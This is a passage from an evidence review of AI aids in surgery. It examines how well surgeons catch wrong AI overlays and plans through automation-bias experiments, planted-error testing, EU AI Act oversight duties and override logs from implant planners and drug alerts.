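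*Artificial Intelligence as the Ultimate Operative Assistant* presents AI-built 3D models of a patient's anatomy chiefly as a way to automate slow work on images, and cites a study of lung surgery and a randomised comparison of AI-enhanced 3D printing with traditional simulation in liver and bile duct surgery. How much such a model changes a surgeon's plan depends heavily on what she would have used instead. If she would have scrolled through flat CT slices, the model might show her an artery that crosses into the segment she meant to remove, and she might choose a different segment. If a technician would have built the same model by hand, her plan would probably be the same, and the AI would save the technician time.

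The table lists the main studies. As its last column shows, only OrthoPilot's developers scored the decisions against an outside standard, and they did not count the changes in plan.

| Study and tool | Decision | Design | Change found | Did anyone judge the change correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks and colleagues: statistical risk calculator | Whether to operate, four emergency cases | Surgeons randomised, 395 with and 384 without | Risk estimates moved; average recommendation did not | No |
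| Tan and colleagues: visual or numeric risk display | Whether to operate, six cancer cases | 333 urologists randomised to three arms | None significant for surgery; some for preoperative services | No |
| *Evaluating the Influence of a Risk Calculator on Physician Risk Perception*: risk calculator | Whether to keep scanning a pancreatic growth | Clinicians randomised, 37 with and 35 without | None significant, but only a very large effect was detectable | No |
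| Gęca and colleagues: ChatGPT-4o | Criteria for stomach cancer surgery | Same survey before (58) and after (48), no control group | Up to 29 points in the group's answers; individual switches unknown | No |
| Birsin and colleagues, as Liu and colleagues report it: ChatGPT-5 | Chemotherapy after colon surgery | Board reconsidered the cases of disagreement | About 15% of 179 cases, on doubtful evidence | Only the board itself |
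| Buhr and colleagues: two small language models | Head and neck cancer treatment | Real board decided, then saw the output | 1 of 17 cases, an added examination | Only the board itself |
| Giusti and colleagues: model trained partly on experts' decisions | Whether to add a knee procedure | 22 surgeons who never saw the output | None possible; 83% concordance | Not applicable |
| Li and colleagues: OrthoPilot | Whole course of orthopaedic care | Crossover, 1,870 cases | Successful cases rose from 16.6% to 27.2%; changed plans not counted | Yes, in the developers' own evaluation |

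## Does a surgeon in the loop catch the AI's errors?

Most studies of changed plans don't establish whether the AI's advice was right, so they can't show whether surgeons reject wrong advice. Measuring that requires cases in which the advice is known to be wrong. A tool good enough to use shouldn't fail often, so researchers usually plant the errors themselves. In the most direct test on surgeons, they accepted about three in five wrong suggestions about where to cut. How much that matters in an operation depends partly on what the surgeon's role in the loop requires her to do.

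### Approving, vetoing and looking

In an approval design, nothing happens until the surgeon agrees. The implant planner's proposal, for example, stays on the screen until she accepts or edits it. She can take as long as her schedule allows, and the patient is no worse off if she has to leave halfway through. But she can approve the proposal with one click, and the software has no way to ensure that she checks it first, which takes several minutes because she has to go back to the CT scan and measure the bone herself.

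In a veto design, the machine acts unless the surgeon stops it. The bone-cutting robot works this way once it starts milling, so an error goes through if she does nothing. She has to watch constantly, recognise the problem, and react between the first visible sign and the damage. If the cutter moves at 5 mm per second and a ligament lies 10 mm away, she has two seconds, minus the time the machine needs to stop. A stop button only helps her interrupt the robot. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, argue that the key safety measure for such systems is recoverability, which means that the operator can recognise a failure, interrupt the system and rescue the patient before the harm is permanent.

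The surgeon doesn't have to respond to the risk calculator or the anatomical overlay, so she has no particular moment at which to ask whether the output is right. She also can't forget a number once she has read it. Optional information therefore carries risks, even though it looks like the safest design.

One trial suggests that the freedom to ignore a tool isn't much protection against its errors. The newsletter AI-Rx describes how 44 physicians worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which they were free to accept, modify or reject. Half the physicians got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their mistakes, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning,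 reports that the wrong advice still misled them. AI-Rx concludes that the solution is better system design rather than better education. The trial doesn't justify that conclusion, because it included no untrained physicians and so can't show how much the training helped.

### Wrong overlays on still frames

Morais and colleagues tested this directly on surgeons in a study published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. According to the summary in *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a STITCHES newsletter article for surgeons, 19 surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays that suggested where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, not the output of a real AI.

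The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy, the share of overlays they correctly accepted or rejected, was 65.4%. Those percentages imply about 160 correct overlays, so the remaining counts can be reconstructed.

| Overlay | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 43 | 28 | 71 |
| Correct | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| All | 166 | 65 | 231 |

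The gap between the two acceptance rates is more informative than the 60.6% alone. It would be zero if surgeons couldn't tell good overlays from bad ones, and 100 points if they always could. The observed gap was 16 points. With samples this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points, and the range is really wider because each surgeon made about a dozen of the judgements.

On these frames, the surgeons' review only slightly reduced the share of wrong overlays, from about 31% of those they saw to 26% of those they accepted. More than half of their rejections (37 of 65) were of correct overlays. A surgeon who accepted every overlay without looking would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons who used their judgement. Accepting everything could still be worse for patients, because a wrong cut near the bile duct can do far more harm than an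 unnecessary rejection.

The 60.6% may overstate automation bias, because some surgeons who accepted a wrong overlay might have picked the same bad spot without it. This matters less for patients, because a hospital that relies on surgeons to catch the software's errors needs them to catch even the errors they would have made themselves.

Still frames also take away a surgeon's best ways of checking. In a real operation she can pull the gallbladder to one side and see which structure moves with it, change the camera angle, or clear away more fat. A surgeon who accepts a wrong line on a photograph might well discover the mistake within seconds of touching the tissue. On the other hand, the overlay is optional information in an operating room, while the experiment asked surgeons whether they accepted it. This probably made them more attentive than usual, and nearly a third of the overlays were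 wrong, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. The figure in live surgery could therefore be better or worse than 60.6%. STITCHES recommends testing such tools for automation bias before clinical use, which seems right either way.

### Experience helps, but not enough

Radiologists had shown a similar weakness three years earlier. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all gave the correct grade 80% to 82% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the very experienced 45.5%.

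The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. Sánchez treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals to investigate rather than demonstrated effects, and points out that the studies of harm don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

If surgeons resemble radiologists in this respect, relying on them to correct Keio University's gallbladder overlay is a problem. Sonoda and colleagues write that the AI is only an aid and that the surgeon makes the final decision about where to dissect, but they built it mainly for less experienced surgeons. The trainees in their test, who had five or six years of postgraduate experience, correctly identified the gallbladder's surface only 62% of the time without the overlay. A surgeon who needs the overlay to find the safe area is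 poorly equipped to notice when it marks the wrong one.

People also often fail to notice when a tool gets worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

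The result from the last block can also be read more encouragingly. The AI was always wrong by then, so every correct answer was a rejection of its advice, and the physicians rejected it in more than half of the cases. But most of them didn't conclude that the tool had broken. A clinician sees one case at a time and can attribute each bad output to a difficult patient. A surgeon may therefore catch a single error but be nearly useless for detecting that a recent software update made the planner worse. The heart-sound study was a laboratory task, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Few real systems would fail so abruptly, though a gradual decline would presumably be even harder to notice.

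Clinicians can still be more accurate overall with AI. Leivaditis and colleagues cite an experiment in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 cases of possible injury to the anterior cruciate ligament of the knee. With AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, a net reduction of about 9 errors per 100 assessments. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6 per 100 assessments.

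The best evidence from real patients supports the same conclusion. Sánchez reports that the MASAI trial in Sweden randomised more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and were equally good at clearing healthy women either way. Clinicians and software can do better together even if the clinicians catch few of the software's errors, provided the software doesn't make many. Good average results are therefore a reason to use the tool, but they don't show that anyone would catch its errors.

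### Plausible answers from language models

A surgeon can compare a wrong overlay with the tissue under it, but a language model's wrong answer can come with reasons that sound like a colleague's. Leon and colleagues tested five language models on 15 detailed scenarios from complex heart surgery, and surgeons rated the answers on ten dimensions. Leivaditis and colleagues report that the models scored very well for understanding the scenario (0.920 out of 1) but poorly for patient safety (0.507) and for avoiding invented facts (0.549). A model can evidently show a good grasp of a case and still propose something unsafe.

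In a second round, the surgeons saw expert-written reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% in the other direction. In the five most heavily weighted dimensions, 10.16% changed from favourable to unfavourable. Leon and colleagues concluded that the main problem was surgeons' readiness to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning.

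Some of these changes must be ordinary inconsistency, as when surgeons plan the same fracture twice and disagree with themselves. But inconsistency alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the excess of 5 percentage points probably reflects errors that the surgeons had missed, though it could also include sound answers that merely differed from the experts'. The surgeons needed a good answer to compare with the model's before they saw these errors, and a surgeon consulting a chatbot about a real patient has no such answer.

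These surgeons only rated answers, so the study doesn't show how many would have chosen an operation based on a bad one. It does suggest that fluent reasoning is a poor guide to safety. STITCHES also summarises a study of AI that narrates gallbladder operations. More targeted instructions made the narration sound more like a surgeon's but didn't make its safety checks reliable.

### What happens in the operating room

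Early studies of AI in live operations were not designed to test whether surgeons catch its errors, although live operations should be the best place to find out. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2022), Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues ran several AI models during three gallbladder removals in Strasbourg in November 2021. The models identified the stage of the operation, the instruments and the anatomy, and assessed whether the surgeon had achieved the critical view of safety. They processed a second copy of the video signal at about 60 frames per second, and the researchers overlaid the predictions on the video. One operation was broadcast live to two surgical congresses.

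The four surgeons who operated didn't see the AI's predictions, although the paper calls the procedures "AI-assisted." The researchers ran the tool in silent mode so that a malfunction couldn't affect the patients and the AI couldn't influence clinical decisions. The study therefore didn't record whether the surgeons would have followed or overruled the predictions.

The study recorded no malfunctions, which is a reasonable first step, but with only three operations the true malfunction rate could still be as high as 63%. The researchers judged the predictions by eye to be of high quality but didn't count how often a label was wrong. BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room* reports that the surgeons, the staff and the congress audience agreed that such predictions could be useful, and that researchers need to understand how to fit them into surgeons' work before promoting them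 for clinical use. These opinions about usefulness don't show whether surgeons would catch errors, and the surgeons couldn't report on that because they had never had to act on a prediction.

Recorded operations offer a compromise between still frames and live surgery. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* showed surgeons videos of bowel operations in which the operating team had injured the patient's ureter or pancreas. Some participants saw the plain video and others saw it with an AI overlay called EUREKA. For one video, recognition of the injury was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −7.4 to 20.8, so the overlay might have improved recognition a lot or slightly worsened it.

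Among surgeons with Japan's certificate of skill in keyhole surgery, 70.4% of those who saw the overlay recognised the injury, compared with 84.6% of those who saw the plain video. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that overlays may distract experts or disrupt the way they search the picture, but they call this explanation speculative. If it is correct, an overlay could impair the surgeons who are best at catching its errors. Participants with the overlay made no more false reports of injury than those without it. The researchers don't treat this as proof of safety, because stopping to check a mistaken suspicion may be the right thing to do in a real operation.

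### Can a better design catch more errors?

Having clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is a popular proposal, but it didn't help in the heart-sound study. In theory, it gives them something to compare with the AI's output, which the heart surgeons in Leon's study lacked until they saw the experts' answers. Neely reports that in the final block, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who formed their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

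This evidence is too weak to show that committing first is harmful. If the 48 physicians were split evenly, the comparison rests on about 24 in each group, in one artificial block of cases. *Who Goes First?* also had too few veterinary radiologists to settle the question. The result may have been disappointing because a tentative first answer doesn't protect anyone from a confident second opinion. A surgeon who can point to her own measurement of a knee may be better able to stick to her answer than a physician with an impression of a heart murmur, but that needs testing. Recording the first plan is still worthwhile because it provides evidence of what the surgeon would have planned without the AI.

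A second option is to show how uncertain the software is, such as by fading the overlay where confidence in the anatomy is lower, or to show nothing when an error is likely. The evidence for this is indirect. Leivaditis and colleagues report an estimate from the knee-ligament experiment that automation bias would fall by 41.7% if the software withheld the answers most likely to mislead. More than half of the errors from automation bias would remain. The method also depends on the software's ability to predict its own errors, and it does not protect against a wrong overlay displayed with high confidence. Surgeons might even come to treat a solid colour as a guarantee that the overlay is correct.

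Constant overlays require attention that nobody can sustain. At 60 frames per second, an hour of surgery produces 216,000 frames, and the overlay could be wrong on any of them. A prompt at a decision point gives the surgeon one thing to check at one time. In gallbladder surgery, the obvious time for a prompt is just before the surgeon divides the duct, when she should have the critical view of safety. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) describes a platform designed to assess that view in real time, because surgeons still achieve it too rarely.

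A prompt there could ask her to name the two structures entering the gallbladder before it displays the software's assessment. That would combine the prompt with an early commitment and take perhaps half a minute. But a false "view achieved" would also come when it could do the most harm, and a surgeon who has come to expect the prompt might look less carefully until it appears. Researchers would need to compare prompts with constant overlays to find out which lets fewer errors through.

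Letting the surgeon hide the overlay is the simplest and least objectionable of these measures. She can look at the bare tissue, decide where she would cut, and then turn the overlay back on. In one planned trial of GoNoGoNet, which colours safe areas green and dangerous ones red, surgeons will be able to ask a coordinator to switch the software off at any point. The result for certified surgeons in the video study gives a weak reason to offer this option. Surgeons are less likely to use it often if they have to ask a coordinator than if they can press a foot pedal.

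### Planting errors on purpose

Hospitals can test which design works best for their surgeons by planting errors in a simulation and counting how many the surgeons catch, as Morais and colleagues did. They should always report both the share of wrong outputs that surgeons reject and the share of correct outputs that they reject. In the gallbladder experiment, these were 39% and 23%. The first number means little without the second, because a surgeon who rejected everything would catch all the errors.

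The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. A green patch over the wrong organ is so easy to catch that the hospital learns nothing from including it. A patch that stops a few millimetres short of the bile duct in a badly inflamed patient is a much better test. Developers can take such errors from their own validation data, where they already know which outputs were wrong.

Choosing how often to plant errors is harder. Morais and colleagues made about 31% of the overlays wrong, and Dratsch and colleagues did the same to 30% of their suggestions after the first ten. People who meet an error in every third case may become suspicious, and they would probably be less vigilant with a tool that fails once in 50 cases. But rarer errors require more cases. Estimating the catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 planted errors, even if every judgement is independent,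 which means 4,800 cases at one error in 50. A practical compromise is to start with a long run of correct outputs, so surgeons get used to relying on the tool, and then insert a few errors without warning.

Surgeons' confidence is no substitute for this kind of test. In the survey by Badaloni and colleagues, 75.5% of surgeons said they were confident relying on clinically validated tools, although most had never used one while operating.

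### What checking costs

Careful review often takes up the time that the AI was supposed to save. Leivaditis and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten thoracic surgeons planned lung operations from 140 cases, with and without AI-built 3D models, and the AI cut planning time by 25%. If a plan takes 20 minutes by hand, the surgeon would save 5. If her hospital required her to complete her own plan before seeing the AI's, she would spend the full 20 minutes, plus a few more comparing the two. That may be a good use of time for a lung resection, but a surgeon planning her hundredth routine knee operation of the year will be tempted to write a careless first plan and accept the AI's.

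Suspicious surgeons also reject good advice. In the same experiment, the AI reduced errors in choosing the procedure by 35%, and a surgeon who dismissed it would lose that benefit. There is similar evidence about where to cut. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, three experts rated the incision lines that surgeons chose with and without AI during robotic stomach surgery tasks. The odds that a line was unsafe were a quarter as high with AI (odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.41). Leivaditis and colleagues argue that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a well-validated system for no good reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically.

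Whether surgeons' caution does more good than harm depends on how often the tool is wrong and how bad it is to follow a wrong overlay compared with rejecting a correct one. Suppose 5% of overlays were wrong in real use, and surgeons rejected correct and wrong ones at the same rates as in the gallbladder experiment. Out of 1,000 overlays, they would reject about 20 of the 50 wrong ones and 220 of the 950 correct ones. Suppose also that surgeons always replaced a rejected overlay with their own choice of line, and that their choice was safe whenever the overlay was wrong. Their review would then do more good than harm only if following a wrong overlay was at least 11 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

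That condition plausibly holds near the bile duct. Rejecting a correct overlay usually delays the surgeon by a minute or leads her to another safe line, while following a wrong one could injure a patient for life. When the choice is between two adjacent implant sizes, the two mistakes are much closer in harm, and surgeons who reject good proposals that often could make their patients worse off. A hospital might therefore reasonably require more scrutiny of the overlay than of the planner, even though surgeons have far more time to check the planner.

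### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight should fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Developers can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out.

The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

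- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

This list is more demanding than "a human must approve the output". Like the FDA, EU lawmakers mention automation bias in their text. But people can know about the bias and still be influenced by it, as the physicians with 20 hours of training were. The requirement to watch for malfunctions also seems hard to meet, given that most participants in the heart-sound study didn't report that the AI had failed, even when asked.

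Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors the overseer must catch. A developer could give surgeons clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a button that hides the overlay, and the surgeons might still accept three in five wrong overlays. It's debatable whether that would count as "effective" oversight, but a planted-error test would at least measure how many errors surgeons miss. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, a requirement the Act doesn't make for surgery.

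## What can override logs show, and what do they hide?

A planted-error test measures which errors surgeons catch in a simulation. The nearest equivalent for real patients is the override log, which records what the tool proposed, what the surgeon did with it and, ideally, why. The override rate, the share of recommendations that surgeons reject or alter, is the easiest figure to calculate from the log, but it is a poor guide to how many errors surgeons miss.

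Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 recommendations from an implant planner, of which 100 are wrong. Surgeons at each hospital override 80.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong recommendations that surgeons reject | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations that surgeons reject | 10 of 900 | 70 of 900 |
| Errors that pass | 30 | 90 |

The surgeons at Hospital B barely do better than chance. If they had rejected 80 recommendations at random, they would have caught 8 of the wrong ones.

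An expert who reviewed only the overrides could tell these two hospitals apart, because 70 of the 80 were justified at A and only 10 at B. At a hypothetical Hospital C, the planner is much worse, and 300 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The surgeons there also reject 70 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, so their overrides look the same as Hospital A's, even though they accept the other 230 wrong recommendations.

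To count the errors that surgeons accept, someone has to review accepted recommendations, though a random sample is enough. Among 200 accepted recommendations from each hospital, a reviewer would expect to find about 7 errors at A, 20 at B and 50 at C. The reviewer shouldn't know which recommendations were accepted, so it makes sense to mix in some overridden ones.

### What an entry should contain

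Suppose a surgeon planning a knee replacement measures the scan herself and records a size 5 component for the thigh bone. The AI planner then proposes size 6, with a stated confidence of 70%. She looks at the 3D view for 40 seconds, approves size 6 and writes "better coverage of the bone". During the operation she finds that size 6 overhangs the bone and implants a size 5 instead.

A log with only the proposal and her approval would show plain agreement. The full sequence shows that she changed her plan after seeing the output, then returned to her original choice once she could see the bone. The table lists the fields that would capture this and what nobody could determine without each one.

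| Field | What is unanswerable without it |
|---|---|
| Case, surgeon and date | Whether a change in the override rate comes from harder cases or from one surgeon's habits |
| Software version | Whether an update made the tool better or worse |
| The surgeon's plan before the output | Whether the plan changed at all after she saw the output |
| The output and its stated confidence | What she accepted or rejected, and whether she was warier of uncertain outputs |
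| Whether and when she saw it | Whether a mismatch is a rejection or an output that she never opened |
| The final plan, and what she did in the operation | Whether the approved plan reached the patient |
| The reason for any difference | Whether she found an error, preferred another technique or had information that the tool lacked |
| Time spent | Whether she had time to check the output |
| Outcome | How the patient fared after the choice she made |

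The surgeon's earlier plan is the most important field because nobody can recover it later. Once she has seen "size 6", she can't reliably reconstruct what she would have chosen without it. If the hospital forgot to log the software version, it can ask the supplier, and if it forgot the outcome, it can look it up or telephone the patient.

The time a surgeon takes to approve a plan is useful mainly for ruling things out. If she approves it four seconds after it appears, she can't have measured the bone again. If she approves it after ten minutes, she may have checked it carefully, or she may have been interrupted by a phone call.

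This kind of entry suits a planner, which gives one proposal at one time, but an anatomical overlay changes with every frame of video. The written record of the operation is little help, because surgeons dictate it afterwards and it gives "a sanitized summary of events", as Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*. They cite video audits in which surgeons had correctly achieved the critical view of safety in only 9% to 16% of gallbladder removals, although guidelines recommend it every time. They call for synchronised recordings of the video, the robot's movements and the device logs. With these, a hospital could at least count how often an instrument entered tissue that the overlay had coloured as dangerous.

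### Reading three answers together

An experiment on ear disease gave researchers the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the doctor's final answer for every case. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear, nose and throat doctors in Seoul diagnosed 100 still images of eardrums. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. The main diagnosis had three options: chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither.

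These data come from an experiment on diagnosis, not a hospital log. Nobody used the answers to treat a patient, and no surgeon chose an operation. But the data are structured as a good log would be.

In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's. In 79.2% of these disagreements, the doctor switched to the AI's answer.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) | All |
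|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Final answer was the AI's | 50 (65.8%) | 157 (84.0%) | 188 (79.7%) | 395 (79.2%) |
| Correct after acceptance | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Correct after rejection | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 31.7% |

The 95.9% mostly reflects the AI's accuracy, since it was right on 95 of the 100 images. The 31.7% means that doctors who held out against the AI were wrong about two times in three, but it doesn't show what share of the AI's errors they caught. The AI was wrong on five images, each seen by 13 doctors, which makes 65 wrong recommendations. The published totals imply that the doctors initially disagreed with between 51 and 56 of these, and they rejected roughly 70% of that group. They also rejected about 15% of the right recommendations they had initially disagreed with. Because there were far more right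 recommendations than wrong ones, most rejections were mistakes.

In the remaining 9 to 14 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong in the same way as the AI's. A log that records only disagreements would miss these errors.

All of the wrong advice came from the same five images, so a different five could easily have changed the 70% a lot. Yi and colleagues also included only images on which two specialists had independently agreed, which probably removed the hardest ones and made the AI look better.

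If the researchers had logged only the AI's answer and the doctor's final answer, they would have counted at least 137 overrides instead of 104, because in 33 cases the doctor's first answer matched the AI's correct one but the answer three months later was wrong. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 cases to the doctors' ordinary inconsistency. The researchers would also have counted more than 1,100 acceptances, without knowing that in about two-thirds of them the doctor had given the same answer before seeing the AI's.

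Inconsistency must also have moved some answers towards the AI, so the AI did not cause all 395 acceptances. Because every doctor worked without the AI first, the study also can't separate the AI's effect from anything the doctors learned or remembered over the three months.

The doctors spent a median of 3 seconds on each image in both sessions, yet they changed their answer in hundreds of cases. A time of 3 seconds in a log therefore doesn't prove that nobody was checking.

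### Surgeons' edits to implant plans

In surgery, joint replacement comes closest to having real override logs, because the planning software stores both the plan it proposed and the plan the surgeon approved. *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues, 2022) uses 5,409 such pairs from 39 surgeons at 38 hospitals. The proposals were the manufacturer's default plans, which come from fixed rules rather than machine learning. Surgeons could change the size, three angles and three positions of each of the two main components, for a total of 14 settings.

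On average, surgeons made 7.13 corrections per knee. Lambrechts and colleagues counted each change of one implant size, half a millimetre or half a degree as one correction, so moving one cut by 2 mm counted as four. The default implant size matched the surgeon's choice in 68.4% of cases for the thigh bone and 73.1% for the shin bone.

Lambrechts and colleagues then trained a separate AI model for each surgeon on 70% of that surgeon's cases, and compared its plans with the approved plans for the rest. The AI's plans would have needed 3.76 corrections per knee, and its sizes matched in 82.2% and 85.0% of cases. (The paper gives the improvement as 39.7%. The fall from 7.13 to 3.76 is actually 47%, so the 39.7% is presumably an average of the surgeons' individual percentages.)

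The 3.76 is a calculated distance, because no surgeon saw or edited an AI plan. The surgeons had started from the default plan, and a surgeon who starts from a different proposal may well end up with a different final plan. She might accept an AI plan that is 1° away from her usual choice because it looks good enough, and so make fewer corrections than the calculation suggests. Lambrechts also works for Materialise, which develops planning software of this kind, and the company's contracts prevent others from examining the data.

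An edit doesn't show that the software made an error. Surgeons disagree about how to align an artificial knee, and Lambrechts and colleagues list seven methods in use, with too little evidence to say which gives patients the best long-term result. The same surgeon may also plan the same knee differently a second time. In *High intra- and inter-observer reliability of planning implant size* (2021), five surgeons planned the same 40 knees repeatedly. They were very consistent about implant size, but of the 12 other settings, only seven had good or excellent agreement when the same surgeon repeated a plan, and only six when different surgeons planned the same knee. So some of the 7.13 corrections would probably change if the same surgeon planned the same knee on another day.

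The models learned each surgeon's own preferences, so fewer corrections mean that a plan looks more like that surgeon's previous plans. This would save time, since one study that Lambrechts and colleagues cite found that surgeons took 8 minutes on average to correct a default plan. But if a surgeon habitually chooses a poor angle, a model trained on her cases will propose it, and the log will show that she accepted it without correction.

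The override rate can depend heavily on where the log stops. *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 95 difficult hip replacements by one surgeon in Fujian, China. He reviewed every plan that the AI generated from the CT scans and changed none of them, so a log that ended at approval would show an override rate of 0%.

In the operating room, however, the cup he implanted in the pelvis matched the planned size in only 59 of the 95 hips, and the stem in the thigh bone matched in 61. Most differences were of one size, but in 15 hips the cup differed from the plan by more than one size. The surgeon was allowed to depart from the plan because of bone quality, missing bone or the tension of the soft tissues. He could judge some of these only during the operation, so the plan may have been reasonable given the scan but wrong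 for the patient.

The 0% is hard to interpret. The plans may have been as good as anyone could make from a scan, or the surgeon may have found it easier to accept them and correct the sizes later, with a full set of implants in the room. Determining whether he could have spotted the wrong sizes beforehand would require a plan he made before seeing the AI's, and Lu and colleagues don't report one.

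Most research on these planners compares the planned size with the implanted size. *The accuracy of artificial intelligence in 3D preoperative planning*, a meta-analysis of hip replacement studies, concludes that AI planning predicts sizes better than traditional planning on flat X-rays. It cites individual studies in which agreement on cup size ranged from about 67% to 94%. This agreement is partly circular when the surgeon can see the plan, because she will probably try the planned size first and keep it if it fits acceptably, even though a neighbouring size might have fitted just as well.

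### What high override rates have meant for drug alerts

Hospitals have much more experience with overrides of drug alerts, which warn doctors that a prescription may interact with another drug or exceed a safe dose. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and aren't AI. Researchers have used patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate, but nobody seems to have done this on a similar scale for surgical tools.

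*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Four results, the first two from the review's own tables, show that the override rate is only loosely connected to the share of overrides judged appropriate.

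| Type of alert | Override rate | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual dose, intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Drug allergy, outpatients | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Drug interaction, primary care | 60.2% | 68.2% |

The intensive care doctors overrode nearly every dose alert and were usually right to do so, which suggests that the alerts were mostly useless. Doctors overrode kidney alerts less often, but they were usually wrong when they did. A hospital that saw only the override rates might retrain the intensive care doctors, when it should fix their alerts and look into the kidney overrides.

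A few people can also account for much of an override rate. In the kidney study, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 40 of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the alerts. These 40 overrode 90.5% of their alerts, while the others averaged 70%. They may have grown tired of the alerts, or the alerts may have been less relevant to their patients. Surgical units are small, so one busy surgeon could determine a hospital's override rate.

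The drug-interaction study checked whether the reasons in the log were true. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides by 62 prescribers at clinics affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software required doctors to choose a reason from a list before overriding a serious alert, and the most common choice was "will monitor as recommended". Reviewers considered 121 of the overrides with this reason appropriate, but the patients' records showed that the doctor had ordered the monitoring in only 43 of them, or 35.5%.

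Other reasons were more reliable. When doctors wrote that the patient had already tolerated the combination, the records supported them in 80.8% of cases. In another 80 cases, doctors chose "other" and left the explanation blank, but reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them, so an empty field doesn't mean that the doctor had no reason. Slight and colleagues picked the prescribers with the highest override rates, so typical doctors may have been more conscientious.

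These results don't show why so many doctors promised monitoring that they didn't order. Some probably meant to order it and forgot. Others may have clicked the first acceptable reason to get past the alert. A doctor might also promise monitoring because it would look responsible to a lawyer, although Slight and colleagues didn't test this.

Surgeons have reason to consider lawsuits when they respond to a planner's recommendation. A surgeon who rejects the recommendation and then has a bad result will have to defend a written disagreement with the software. She has an incentive to write "patient's anatomy unsuitable" instead of "I don't trust this program", even if the second reason would be more useful to the people who maintain the program. She also has an incentive to accept a plan she doubts, particularly if she must give a reason for every override but not for an acceptance. A hospital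 could reduce that imbalance by asking for a short reason after a random sample of acceptances, and by collecting candid comments about the software separately from the patient's record. Whether those comments would stay out of court depends on local law.

Drug alerts are an imperfect model for surgery. A prescriber may dismiss dozens in a day, but implant-planning software makes one proposal per operation, so a surgeon is less likely to dismiss it out of fatigue. An overlay that flashes warnings throughout an operation would be much more like drug alerts.

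### When the rate changes, or the outcome is missing

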